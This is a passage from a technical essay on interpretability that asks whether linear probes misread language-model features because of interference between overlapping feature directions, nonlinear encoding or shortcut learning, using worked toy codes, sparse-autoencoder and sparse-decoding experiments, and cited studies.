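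Using deviations gives us more data than counting mistakes. A probe that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 mistakes on 1,000 texts, but each of the 1,000 texts has a deviation. Using deviations also avoids a selection effect. A text counts as a false alarm only if something raised the probe's output, so a study of false alarms alone will always find features that raise the output.

The fourth step involves no fitting, because the frozen probe and the dictionary already determine every overlap. If we instead fitted a weight for each of 16,000 features by regression, we could match the errors on a few thousand texts perfectly without explaining them.

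There seems to be no published study that regresses a probe's errors directly on co-active features, although a brief search could have missed one. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) is similar, but it looks for SAE features that predict a language model's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, not a probe's errors.

### Why the contributions always add up

A close match in the last step is weaker evidence than it looks. For any dictionary, we can write the activations as

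f = Σ zⱼdⱼ + r,

where r is whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild. Because the probe is linear, its output is

⟨b, f⟩ = Σ zⱼ⟨b, dⱼ⟩ + ⟨b, r⟩.

This equation holds however the model stores the feature. If the dictionary reconstructs the activations well, r is small and the contributions add up to nearly the whole output, even for a feature that the model encodes nonlinearly. Random directions and shuffled lists will do worse because they reconstruct the activations less well, so beating them shows only that the dictionary fits the activations, not that interference caused the errors.

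*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) splits the output of a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B in this way, using a dictionary of 16,384 directions. The reconstructions had an average cosine of 0.89 with the real activations and a normalised squared error of 0.21. The remainder was therefore about 46% as long as the activations (the square root of 0.21). A single feature usually makes up a much smaller part of the activations than that, so the remainder could contain much of what a probe reads.

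Tiwari and colleagues tested which of the probe's features the model uses by subtracting sets of features from the activations and checking whether the model's true-or-false answers changed. Subtracting the 16 features with the largest overlap with the probe changed 6.1% of the answers. Subtracting 16 features chosen by both overlap and activation changed 17.6%. Subtracting a feature also changes the probe's output, but by exactly the feature's value times its overlap with the probe, so only the effect on the model's answers provides new information.

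Two small codes from earlier sections show that co-activation analysis can go badly wrong. Suppose an SAE learns two opposite directions on a single axis and never uses both at once. In the country code, food texts lie at 1 if they mention a country and at 3 if they don't, while other texts lie at −1 if they mention a country and at −3 if they don't. The SAE represents food texts with a "food" feature and the others with a "no food" feature, each with a value of 1 or 3, and reconstructs all four positions exactly. The rule "country if above −2" is wrong only on food texts that don't mention a country. "Food" is therefore active on every error and accounts for the entire output, so the analysis wrongly blames interference from food.

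In Shi and colleagues' opposed pair, f = z₁ − z₂, the errors occur when French and code are both present and cancel out, so the SAE lists neither feature. The analysis therefore finds no co-active features to account for the errors, although interference caused all of them. It has now given the wrong answer for both encodings.

We can separate the two codes by checking whether the target feature's own contribution stays constant. For this we need labels for a second feature, and they should come from people or from the way the texts were written, because the SAE may miss exactly the cases that matter. Let m₁₁ be the probe's average output when both features are present, m₁₀ when only the target is, m₀₁ when only the other feature is, and m₀₀ when neither is. Then

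(m₁₁ − m₀₁) − (m₁₀ − m₀₀)

is the target's effect when the other feature is present minus its effect when the other feature is absent. Statisticians call this an interaction. If every feature adds a fixed vector, and the groups of texts don't differ in other relevant ways, it is zero.

For the opposed pair, the interaction is (0 + 1) − (1 − 0) = 0. For the country code, it is (1 − 3) − (−1 + 3) = −4. For the invented probe that missed French song lyrics, it is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, but it would be zero if lyrics lowered the output equally in both languages.

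### Adding the feature to matched texts

Groups of texts that differ in a target feature usually differ in other ways too. For example, French songs may have different subjects from English ones. A paired-text test reduces this problem by comparing two versions of the same text, one with the feature and one without. We subtract one version's activations from the other's and repeat this in many contexts. By the fixed-vector criterion, a linear representation should give the same difference every time.

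The two small codes give clearly different results:

| Code | Context | Without target | With target | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pair, adding "French" | no code | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Opposed pair, adding "French" | code | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Country code, adding "country" | no food | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| Country code, adding "country" | food | 3 | 1 | −2 |

In the opposed pair, French raises the probe's output by 1 even on the texts that the probe gets wrong. The output starts from −1 on those texts, so it doesn't reach the threshold. If we know that a text contains code, we can add 1 to the output to correct for the code, and the probe then works.

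Correcting for food leaves the country probe at chance, because food reverses the direction of the country signal instead of adding to it. Food texts have an average position of 2 and the others −2. If we subtract these averages, the texts that mention a country lie at −1 and 1, and so do the texts that don't. Another solution to the BlueDot puzzle, *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle TAIS*, calls the hidden feature "a pure XOR with food", which also implies a reversal. As with "black" in Othello-GPT, a feature that reverses may still have a linear description in terms of other features.

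Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so we need to summarise how much the differences agree. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) used the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference. They studied six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Each pair was one prompt with two completions, only one of which showed the desired behaviour.

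They used this alignment to predict how reliably adding the mean difference to the activations would steer the model towards the behaviour. Alignment and steering reliability had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. A single vector therefore describes some behaviours much better than others, but they did not examine probe errors or investigate why alignment was low.

Alignment can be low even when features are encoded linearly. Bhattarai and Alhanai also measured alignment on artificial activations, each an exact sum of fixed vectors. It still varied, and tended to be lower when more unrelated features were active, with a rank correlation of −0.33.

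### Edits and normalisation that spoil the test

Most edits change more than one feature. Translating an English text into French also adds accented letters, changes the word order and may alter the tone. Suppose an edit adds the target's vector, of length 1, and also switches n other features on or off. If all the vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other, the difference has length √(1 + n), and its cosine with the target's vector is

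1/√(1 + n).

With three side effects, the cosine between the difference and the target's vector is only 0.5. Two such differences with unrelated side effects have a cosine of 0.25 with each other, even though the target's vector is the same in both. This low cosine could easily be mistaken for evidence of a context-dependent encoding.

Averaging helps if the side effects vary from pair to pair. We can make N pairs in prose and N in song lyrics, average the differences within each group, and compare the two averages. With n random side effects per pair, the expected cosine between them is about

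1/(1 + n/N).

For n = 3, the expected cosine is 0.91 with 30 pairs per group and 0.99 with 300. If the model stores French differently in lyrics, the cosine will level off below 1 however many pairs we add. This is a better test than the scatter of the individual differences.

Averaging doesn't remove a side effect that occurs in every pair. If every translation adds accented letters, the test will show a constant shift, but that shift will be the vector for French plus the vector for accents. If translations add accents in prose but not in code comments, where programmers often avoid them, the shift will depend on context even though both features have fixed vectors. We can check for this by using pairs that differ only in accents, such as English texts with "café" and "cafe", and subtracting that difference. Swapping one word for another of the same kind, as Gupta and colleagues did with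 the days of the week, causes fewer side effects.

Normalisation causes a different problem. As well as making a feature's vector shorter on texts with larger activations, it can change the vector's direction. RMS normalisation puts every activation vector on a sphere, so adding a feature can only move it along the surface. If u is the direction of the activations before the edit and a is a small added vector, the normalised shift is proportional to

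a − ⟨u, a⟩u.

The part of a that points along the existing activations disappears. If the cosine between a and u is 0.3, the normalised shift has a cosine of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, with a. The part that disappears depends on u, and therefore on the context. Many models also multiply each dimension by a learned constant after normalising, but this is the same linear operation on every text, so it adds no dependence on context.

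The simplest remedy is to run the test on activations from before the layer's normalisation. This doesn't remove the effects of earlier normalisations, which may have changed how strongly previous layers wrote the feature. A shift that keeps its direction but varies in length is therefore weaker evidence of a special nonlinear code than one that turns or reverses.

### Alternating and simultaneous interference

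Interference can also leave a recognisable pattern in the errors. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when only one of two overlapping features is present and the model has to detect that the other is absent. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present and the model has to detect both, rather than one at double strength.

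For a linear probe, the sign of a feature's overlap with the probe determines whether the feature causes false alarms or misses. Suppose the target adds 1 to the probe's score and the threshold is 0.5. A feature that adds 0.6 causes a false alarm when it appears without the target, but no error when both are present, because the total of 1.6 is still above the threshold. A feature that adds −0.6 causes no error by itself, but causes a miss when it appears with the target, because the total drops to 0.4. A co-activation analysis can therefore check which features accompany the errors, and also whether those with positive overlaps accompany false alarms and those with negative overlaps accompany misses.

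Two rare, independent features seldom occur together. If each is present with probability p, exactly one is present with probability 2p(1 − p) and both with probability p². At p = 0.01, these probabilities are 1.98% and 0.01%, so inputs with exactly one feature, where alternating interference is possible, are 198 times as common as inputs with both.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that simultaneous interference is harder for a network to correct, and that small trained networks mostly avoid it by not overlapping features that often occur together. Features that never occur together, such as two phrases ending at the same token, have no simultaneous interference, so a model loses little by overlapping them. In the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to "social security" and also to many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated "social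 security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

The study defines the two kinds of interference conceptually but doesn't count how many probe errors each one causes. It also describes a limit of co-activation analysis. If a probe recognises athletes poorly from one neuron but well from several, the model may have spread a single "athlete" feature over several neurons, or it may have a separate neuron for each sport. Co-activation can help distinguish these cases, because with separate neurons only one should respond to each athlete. But it wouldn't help with "living female soccer player", because separate neurons for living, female and soccer player would all respond together, just as they would if the model had spread one feature across the three.

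### Predicting a model's failures from angles

The most extensive evidence that overlapping features cause errors in language models comes from errors in the models' answers, not in probes. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried to predict which combinations of concepts a model would fail on without running it on those combinations. For example, to give the birth year of the author of *1984*, a model first has to find the author and then that person's birth year. They took the activations for "author of 1984" and "birthyear of George Orwell" from separate prompts and measured the angle between them. Their interference score for two concepts is half the absolute cosine of this angle, so it is zero when the vectors are at right angles. For more than two concepts, the score is based on the one that overlaps most with the others.

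To focus on failures of combination, the test included only questions for which the model could answer both parts separately. Llama-3.2-3B still failed on 78.4% of the combined questions. Ranking the questions by interference score gave an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.873, compared with 0.784, the failure rate, for a random ranking. The interference score's correlation with a correct answer was −0.210, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation in correctness.

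They tested factual recall in ten languages in a similar way, comparing the activations for a fact in English with the main directions of activations for text in the other language. The score was higher than the failure rate in all ten, but the margin varied widely. In Dutch the score was 0.419 against a failure rate of 0.219, and in Korean it was 0.769 against 0.710.

The results for the two-step questions depend on one choice in the analysis. Activations cluster by type of prompt, and Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before measuring the angles. Without this step, the precision–recall score fell to 0.778, slightly worse than random, and the correlation with correct answers changed from −0.210 to +0.178. They explain that the clusters differ in both typical angle and difficulty, which hides the relationship within each cluster. This is plausible, and they show the relationship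 within clusters, but they identified the clusters by looking at plots of the activations. A test with clusters chosen in advance would be more convincing.

Lu and colleagues ran a more controlled test on small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". In 11 of 13 settings, the interference score correlated more strongly with errors than concept frequency or co-occurrence in the training data did. They then trained models on identical data with different random seeds and kept 75 that still made enough errors to analyze. If a model's own geometry matters, its own score should predict its errors better than the other 74 models' scores do. On average, its own score ranked 42nd from the bottom, where chance would give 38th. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, so the score may mostly reflect difficulty common to all models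 trained on the same data.

Good readouts can often compensate for overlap between two features, so it also isn't obvious why overlap should matter. Lu and colleagues suggest that it matters because the model's later layers read the features imperfectly. They prove that if each readout vector is off by at most a given amount, the upper limit on the resulting error grows when the active features point in similar directions. For two vectors of length 1, however, the relevant factor is 1 when they are perpendicular and only √2 when they are parallel. The actual effect could be smaller than this limit.

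The study makes interference a more plausible cause of errors in language models, but it doesn't test for nonlinear encoding. Similar concepts may be hard to combine because their representations interfere, or because one concept changes how the model stores the other. The score also ignores the sign of the cosine, which affects a probe's cross-talk. A direct test would train a probe for each concept on simple prompts, run it on the combined prompts, and check whether its output rises or falls by the amount predicted from the overlaps.

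### What sparse autoencoders leave out

If co-active features don't account for a probe's errors, the explanation must be in r, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. This part isn't necessarily nonlinear. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined it in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using "dark matter" to mean the variance that SAEs leave unexplained.

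They trained a linear regression to predict the SAE's error vector from the original activations. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE and the layer. In the middle layers, enlarging the dictionary reduced the predictable part of the error, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same size if the number of active features didn't change. They suggest that the predictable part contains features the SAE has not yet learned.

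The part of the SAE's error that can't be predicted linearly doesn't have to come from nonlinear encoding. Suppose a layer stores one feature linearly, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the SAE has learned the feature's direction perfectly but outputs zero for any strength below 0.5. The error then equals the feature's strength when that is below 0.5, and zero otherwise. The best linear prediction of this error has an R² of only 0.2. The other 80% looks nonlinear because of the SAE's threshold, even though the model encodes the feature linearly.

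Engels and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in an appendix. They ran an SAE's reconstructions, which are exact sums of fixed directions, through the same SAE again as if they were activations. They added random noise either to these artificial activations or to the SAE's output. The estimate of the unpredictable part correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the output, but only at 0.14 with the noise added to the activations. This suggests that the unpredictable part is mostly error that the SAE itself introduces. But random noise may be a poor substitute for real nonlinear features, and the method didn't work as expected on sums of random vectors.

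Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. They kept the dictionary but replaced the SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that chooses the active features for each input step by step. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the unpredictable part hardly changed. If the encoder's mistakes were the main cause, a better encoder should have reduced the unpredictable part more. The cause could be slightly wrong dictionary directions, which a new encoder can't correct, or something in the model that no sparse dictionary can describe.

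The part of the error that a linear regression can predict may not be stored linearly either. Suppose a model stored the days of the week on a circle in a plane of their own, and the SAE ignored that plane. A linear regression could predict the missing part perfectly by projecting the activations onto the plane, whether the circle represented seven separate features or one feature that follows a curve.

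In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones. Their remaining error was smaller and harder to predict with linear regression, which supports the idea that the predictable part largely consists of missing features. O'Neill and colleagues call the remaining error "more purely nonlinear", but we would expect the same result if the new SAEs had learned more of the features and still made encoding mistakes.

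The size of r matters less than ⟨b, r⟩, r's contribution to the probe's output. This contribution can be small even when r is large, if r is nearly orthogonal to b. If ⟨b, r⟩ is about the same on right and wrong answers, the dictionary has captured what matters for the errors. If it differs enough to account for the errors, we can't tell from this analysis whether they come from a missing feature, a mistake by the SAE or a nonlinear code.

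### Correlated and missing features

Features that tend to occur together make it hard to know which one is responsible for an error. Suppose "mentions Paris" has an overlap of only 0.05 with the French probe, while "food" has an overlap of 0.4. Food is present in 60% of texts about Paris and in 10% of other texts. If we regress the probe's output on Paris alone, among English texts, Paris will appear to raise it by

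0.05 + (0.6 − 0.1) × 0.4 = 0.25.

Four-fifths of this effect is due to food. Including both Paris and food in the regression separates their effects if we have a label for food and enough texts that contain only one of the two. Calculating the contributions from the overlaps also separates them, but only if the dictionary directions are right. They may be wrong, because an SAE trained on the same texts may have learned one direction for Paris and food together.

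A probe may rely on correlated features when they help it on most texts, as "December" helps with "Christmas". It can then err on a text because a helpful feature is absent, and a list of the features active on that text won't include it. Vompa notes that interference can also suppress active features, so an SAE might leave those off the list too. The analysis should therefore compare each feature's contribution on a text with its average for that text's label, so that unusually low contributions count as much as unusually high ones.

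Even very large dictionaries are incomplete. O'Neill and colleagues cite a study of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the model could name every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. They also cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds learn substantially different features. Repeating a co-activation analysis with two or three dictionaries is therefore a useful check. If the analysis attributes the errors to a Paris feature with one dictionary and to an accented-letter feature with another, neither answer is reliable.

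A feature missing from our list can also make linear storage look nonlinear. Suppose the model has an unlisted feature for French songs, which has an overlap of −0.7 with the French probe. French prose gets an output of 1, French songs get 0.3, and English texts of both kinds get 0. The interaction is −0.7, the same as if the model stored French more weakly in songs. The paired-text test can't separate these explanations, because translating an English song into French also activates the missing feature. We would need evidence that the model represents "French song" as a separate feature.

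## Using sparse decoders and new feature combinations as a test

Researchers can keep the linear probe and use co-activation analysis to try to explain its errors. They can also replace the probe with a sparse decoder, which estimates the values of all active features together, and see whether the errors disappear. If interference caused the errors, a decoder that has the directions of the interfering features should be able to correct them.

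A sparse decoder is nonlinear, but it can only describe activations as a sum of a few fixed directions. These directions are usually learned from unlabelled activations, so they don't depend on the labels of the feature under test. If the decoder recovers a feature that a linear probe misreads, this supports the explanation that the model stores the feature linearly and interference causes the probe's errors. An MLP might correct the same errors, but that would reveal little about how the model stores the feature.

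### Solving for the active features

Let D be a dictionary with one direction per column. For each activation vector f, the decoder looks for the list of feature values h that minimises

½‖f − Dh‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …).

The squared term measures how badly the values reconstruct the activations. The other term, the L1 penalty, charges for every nonzero value in proportion to its size, which pushes most values to exactly zero. Barin-Pacela and colleagues solve this problem with FISTA, an algorithm from 2009, which works as follows:

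1. Set every feature value to zero.
2. Subtract the current reconstruction Dh from the activations. The remainder is what the current values don't explain.
3. Take the weighted sum of the remainder with each dictionary direction, multiply it by a small step size η, and add it to that feature's value.
4. Move every value towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 100 to 300 times. From the third round on, start each round by pushing the values a little further in the direction of their last change, which speeds things up.

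Once we have chosen D and λ, there is nothing left to train. The algorithm starts from zero on every input, so it doesn't depend on which features occurred together in past data.

We can try this on the crowded plane from the first section, where "cat" has the vector (1, 0), "happy" has (0.6, 0.8) and "French" has (0, 1). No linear probe could read "happy" correctly there. For a happy text with neither of the other features, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.5 give:

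| Round | cat | happy | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.345 |
| final | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

All three values rise in the first round because all three vectors overlap with the activations. After that, "happy" grows and gradually takes over the part the other two had explained. Its final value is 0.9 instead of 1 because of the penalty.

The same preference for small totals gives a wrong answer on a French text that is about cats but isn't happy, which lies at (1, 1). The true values add up to 2, but 1.25 for "happy" and 0.25 for "cat" reconstruct the same point with a total of 1.5. Sparse decoding works only if few features are active relative to the number of dimensions, so if it fails on a layer where many are active, the features may still be represented linearly.

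Success isn't conclusive either. The dictionary with opposite "food" and "no food" directions reconstructs the country code exactly, using a value of 1 for texts that mention a country and 3 for the others. A linear probe trained on the "food" and "no food" values detects "country" perfectly, because their sum is below 2 exactly when the text mentions a country. A stricter test is to check whether any single value tracks the feature. Neither does here, and the best AUC from one value is 0.625.

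### Why a perfect probe fails on a new pair

A linear probe can do well on familiar inputs despite strong interference, because its weights only have to work for the combinations of features in its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore test decoders on combinations that never occurred in training.

The smallest example has three features in a plane, labelled here "French", "food" and "software". At most two are active at once, and the strengths of active features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The training data contains French with food and food with software, but never French with software. The probe's task is to classify whether the strength of French is above 0.5.

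Suppose the three vectors are 120 degrees apart, and the one for French is twice as long as the others. The only linear probe that is perfect on the training pairs has the output

z₁ − ½z₃,

where z₁ is the strength of French and z₃ that of software. Food contributes nothing. The probe does overlap with software, but this never matters in training, because whenever software is active, French is absent and the right answer is no anyway.

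On the new pair, software lowers the probe's output on texts that contain French. The probe now returns yes only if z₁ is above ½ + ½z₃, so it misses half of the texts where French is above 0.5. It gives no false positives, and its accuracy is 75%. Training on more data from the old pairs would produce the same probe. A decoder given the three vectors can still classify every text correctly, because each point in the plane lies between only two of them.

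### Results with thousands of features

The larger simulations have between 50 and 10,000 features with random directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues choose a target feature and split the rest into two halves. In training, the target appears only with features from one half, while inputs without the target can contain features from either half. Every test input contains the target with features from the other half. The target's strength is above 0.5 on half of the test inputs, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

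FISTA with the true directions (the "oracle") had an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations at every size. The activations therefore always contained the information, and a decoder that assumes linear storage could recover it.

In practice we don't know the true directions, so the researchers also learned a dictionary by alternating between running FISTA and adjusting the directions to improve the reconstruction. With up to 500 features, this method scored 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. In a separate experiment with 100 features in 47 dimensions and at least 1,000 training examples, the scores were 0.88 and 0.68, so the size of the advantage depends on the setup.

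The learned dictionary got much worse as the number of features grew. At 5,000 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.25 with the true ones, and at the largest sizes its accuracy fell below the linear probe's. Its scores on familiar and new combinations stayed close, which suggests the dictionary was bad for both.

The linear probe's results at 10,000 features depend strongly on the metric. The average correlation between its outputs and the true feature values was only 0.07, but its AUC for the target on new combinations was about 0.93. The random-direction estimate showed the same pattern, where cross-talk ruined R² but hardly affected the ranking.

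### A gain of 0.2 points on real activations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on eight text classification datasets, including professions in biographies, sentiment in product reviews and the topics of news stories. They trained a logistic probe on each method's feature values and another on the raw activations. The mean test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Pythia-70M |
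|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 95.79 | 92.38 |
| Linear probe on raw activations | 95.62 | 92.21 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 94.63 | 92.21 |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the sparse autoencoder on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. A corrigendum changed the error bars in the Gemma results from standard deviations to standard errors, but the conclusions stayed the same.

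The advantage over the linear probe is 0.17 points on both models, or fewer than two texts in 1,000. On Gemma this is about 2.4 times the combined standard error, slightly below the usual threshold for significance with only three runs per method. On Pythia it is about the size of the variation between runs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the noise in similar tests by scoring one fixed autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B five times. When the probe could use only five features, a difference between two single runs had to be about 0.8 to 1.2 points to be reliable. Averaging over runs and using all the features should reduce the noise, but a gain of 0.17 points is still hard to distinguish from zero.

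If the Gemma gain is taken at face value, sparse coding corrected about one error in 25, lowering the error rate from 4.38% to 4.21%. Interference could cause more than 4% of the errors, because the learned dictionary may be too inaccurate to correct most of the interference, as it was in the larger simulations. The gain may also have nothing to do with interference, because a probe on 16,384 feature values has many more weights to fit than a probe on the raw activations.

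Interference could be strong even if a sparse decoder showed no gain over the linear probe. In the three-feature example, the linear probe makes no errors on the training pairs, so the sparse decoder does better only on the new pair. These datasets can't reveal this difference because their test texts contain the same mix of feature combinations as their training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

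### Sparse autoencoder probes against ordinary baselines

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison on language models, found no advantage for sparse autoencoders. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they trained a logistic probe on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

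The researchers imagined an engineer who has five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and an MLP, and picks whichever does best on validation data. They then checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the choices improved the engineer's test AUC. This avoided favouring the autoencoders by testing many of their probes and reporting only the best one. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The autoencoder probes didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either, and in a direct comparison they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

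Probes on autoencoder features also did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. In one task, probes trained on English texts had to detect the phrase "living room" in French texts. One autoencoder feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and colleagues had suspected that the probes relied on irrelevant features, but removing those features raised the AUC by only 0.02 to 0.05 on two tasks. On a third task, the probe needed all eight of its features.

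"Living room" in French is in effect a new combination of a meaning and a language. The result doesn't show whether the model stores the phrase along different directions in the two languages or has a shared direction that the autoencoder failed to learn.

The results are also weak evidence against interference, because an autoencoder's encoder has much the same weakness as a linear probe. It calculates each feature's value in a single pass, from one weighted sum and a threshold. If "French" and "food" overlap, it can't lower the value for "food" when "French" explains the activations better. FISTA can, because each round adjusts the values using the part of the activations that the previous values left unexplained.

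### Is the learned dictionary at fault?

Anyone who believes that models store features linearly can reply that sparse decoding would work much better with the right dictionary. The simulations support this, since the oracle succeeded where learned dictionaries failed.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues have given two different accounts of what goes wrong with sparse autoencoders. In the conference proceedings abstract, they attribute the problem to the fixed encoder and report that running an iterative solver on each input helps substantially, even with an autoencoder's own dictionary. In the later version, they attribute it to the dictionary. With 5,000 features, replacing the encoder with FISTA raised the correlation with the true values from about 0.25 to at most 0.4 for some autoencoders, while the oracle reached about 0.95. On these figures, the encoder matters somewhat, but the dictionary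 matters more.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives further evidence that autoencoders can fail when the linear representation hypothesis is true. Its artificial activations are exact sums of fixed feature directions in 768 dimensions. There are up to 16,384 features, with about 34 active at a time. The features are correlated and form hierarchies, as "dog" and "golden retriever" would. None of the five types of autoencoder trained on these activations recovered the features perfectly.

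The benchmark also shows why we can't judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations. One type of autoencoder chooses its active features one by one, each time subtracting what it has already explained. It reconstructed activations well by exploiting the overlaps between features, without learning the true ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that another autoencoder explained 89% of the variance on the same benchmark, but the average cosine between true directions and their closest learned ones was only 0.50. Shi and colleagues cite autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

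The reply is therefore plausible, but it could excuse any failure unless we specify what would count against it. One test is to learn a dictionary in the same way, and with the same amount of data, from artificial activations like those in the control for interference. If the method recovers the artificial directions accurately but sparse decoding still fails on the real layer, we can no longer reasonably blame the dictionary. At the moment, learned dictionaries fail on artificial data with 5,000 features, so we can learn little from a failure on a language model.

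For another test, we can estimate the target's direction from matched pairs of texts, rather than learn it from unlabelled data, and add it to the dictionary. We then check whether the feature adds the same vector in new combinations. If it adds a different vector there, a better estimate of the old direction won't help.

A third option is to use networks whose features we already know, such as the models trained on board games that Kantamneni and colleagues suggest. They also point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. If so, a correct dictionary could barely change ordinary benchmark scores, and we would see its value only by testing new combinations of features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* distinguishes doubts about current autoencoders from doubts about more ambitious versions of the approach.

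### What a failure on new combinations can mean

A linear probe can also fail on new combinations because of nonlinear encoding. Suppose again that "French" adds (1, 0) in prose and (0, 1) in song lyrics, but that the training data contains no French lyrics. The probe learns only the vector (1, 0), so it misses all French lyrics. A sparse decoder misses them too, because a dictionary learned from the training texts has no direction for French in lyrics. The decoder will either leave that part of the activations unexplained or attribute it to other features.

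A third possible cause is shortcut learning, as when a probe for "Christmas" relies on "December". If every French text in a probe's training data is about food, the probe may make errors on French texts about software, even if all the feature vectors are at right angles and so don't interfere. Training on a better mix of texts would fix this.

These causes make different predictions, assuming that the new texts don't differ from the old ones in other ways:

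| Cause | Do the separate effects of the two features add up on the new combination? | Does sparse decoding with an accurate dictionary help? | Does retraining the linear probe on all combinations help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | yes | yes, if few enough features are active | only if the probe can avoid the overlaps |
| Nonlinear encoding | not in general | no, if the feature needs a new direction | only if one probe fits every context |
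| Shortcut learning | yes | yes, if the classifier uses only the target's value | yes |

The simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues mix interference with a strong shortcut. With 100 features and 10 active at once, over 99.9% of the training inputs without the target contain at least one feature from the withheld half, while none of the inputs with the target do. A linear probe therefore learns to treat those features as evidence against the target, but every test input contains such features. The oracle mostly avoids this problem because it recovers the target's value directly, so its classifier gains nothing from the shortcut. Some of the linear probe's errors may thus come from the choice of training combinations rather than a lack of dimensions. Training another probe on all combinations and testing it on the same inputs would show how many errors are due to that choice.

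Researchers have run more tests of this kind on vision models than on language models. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) studied when linear probes trained on some combinations of yes-or-no concepts work on all of them. They proved that if probes trained on different permitted sets of combinations must also give the same probabilities, each concept has to add a fixed vector at right angles to those of the other concepts. In the image models they tested, representations closer to this ideal did better on unseen combinations. Success on new combinations is therefore evidence of both linear storage and small overlaps, but a failure could mean that either one is missing.

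Kutluozen and colleagues trained linear probes to locate people and animals in computer-drawn scenes, then tested them on scenes in a different visual style. For the image model DINOv3, the average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. They had subtracted each style's average activations, so a constant offset between styles can't explain the drop. But the model might represent position differently in each style, or other features that vary within the new style might interfere with the probe.

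Withholding a combination from the training data always creates some risk that the probe will learn a shortcut. If the data includes English songs but no French ones, "song" becomes evidence against "French". We can avoid this by training the probe only on prose, in both languages, so that the difference between songs and prose can't help it fit the training data. We can then calculate the interaction between "French" and "song" from the probe's average outputs, as in the previous section. The interaction should be zero if the features add up.

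## When both explanations fit the same data

A nonzero interaction between "French" and "song" shows that the two features don't simply sum. Storage could still be linear, because we can always include a third feature to account for the difference.

### Turning a nonlinear code into a linear one

Let a and b be yes-or-no features, and let f₀₀, f₁₀, f₀₁ and f₁₁ be the average activations for the four combinations, with a's value first. Whatever these four vectors are,

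f = f₀₀ + a(f₁₀ − f₀₀) + b(f₀₁ − f₀₀) + ab(f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + f₀₀).

The product ab is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. If the last bracket isn't zero, the code is nonlinear in a and b, because the vector that a adds depends on b. But the same code is linear in a, b and ab, since each of the three adds a fixed vector. (We can count the constant f₀₀ as a feature that is always present.)

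With more features, we can add products of three, four or more until any code becomes linear. At the extreme, each text has a feature that occurs only in it, whose vector is that text's activations. The equation f = Az then holds exactly for any network, with only one active feature per text. Nobody would accept that list as a description of a model, but the equation allows it. The claim that a model stores features linearly can be wrong only if something limits which features we may list.

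### What the extra features cost

A list of 1,000 features has 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Adding just the pairs makes the list about 500 times as long.

Treating each pair of features as a feature of its own also makes more features active at once. A text with 20 active features has 190 active pairs, for a total of 210 active features. In the random-direction estimate for a layer with 4,096 dimensions, this raises the standard deviation of the cross-talk from 0.07 to 0.23. At a threshold of 0.5, the false alarm rate rises from almost zero to 1.4%. Pairs with shorter vectors would interfere less, but they would be harder to read.

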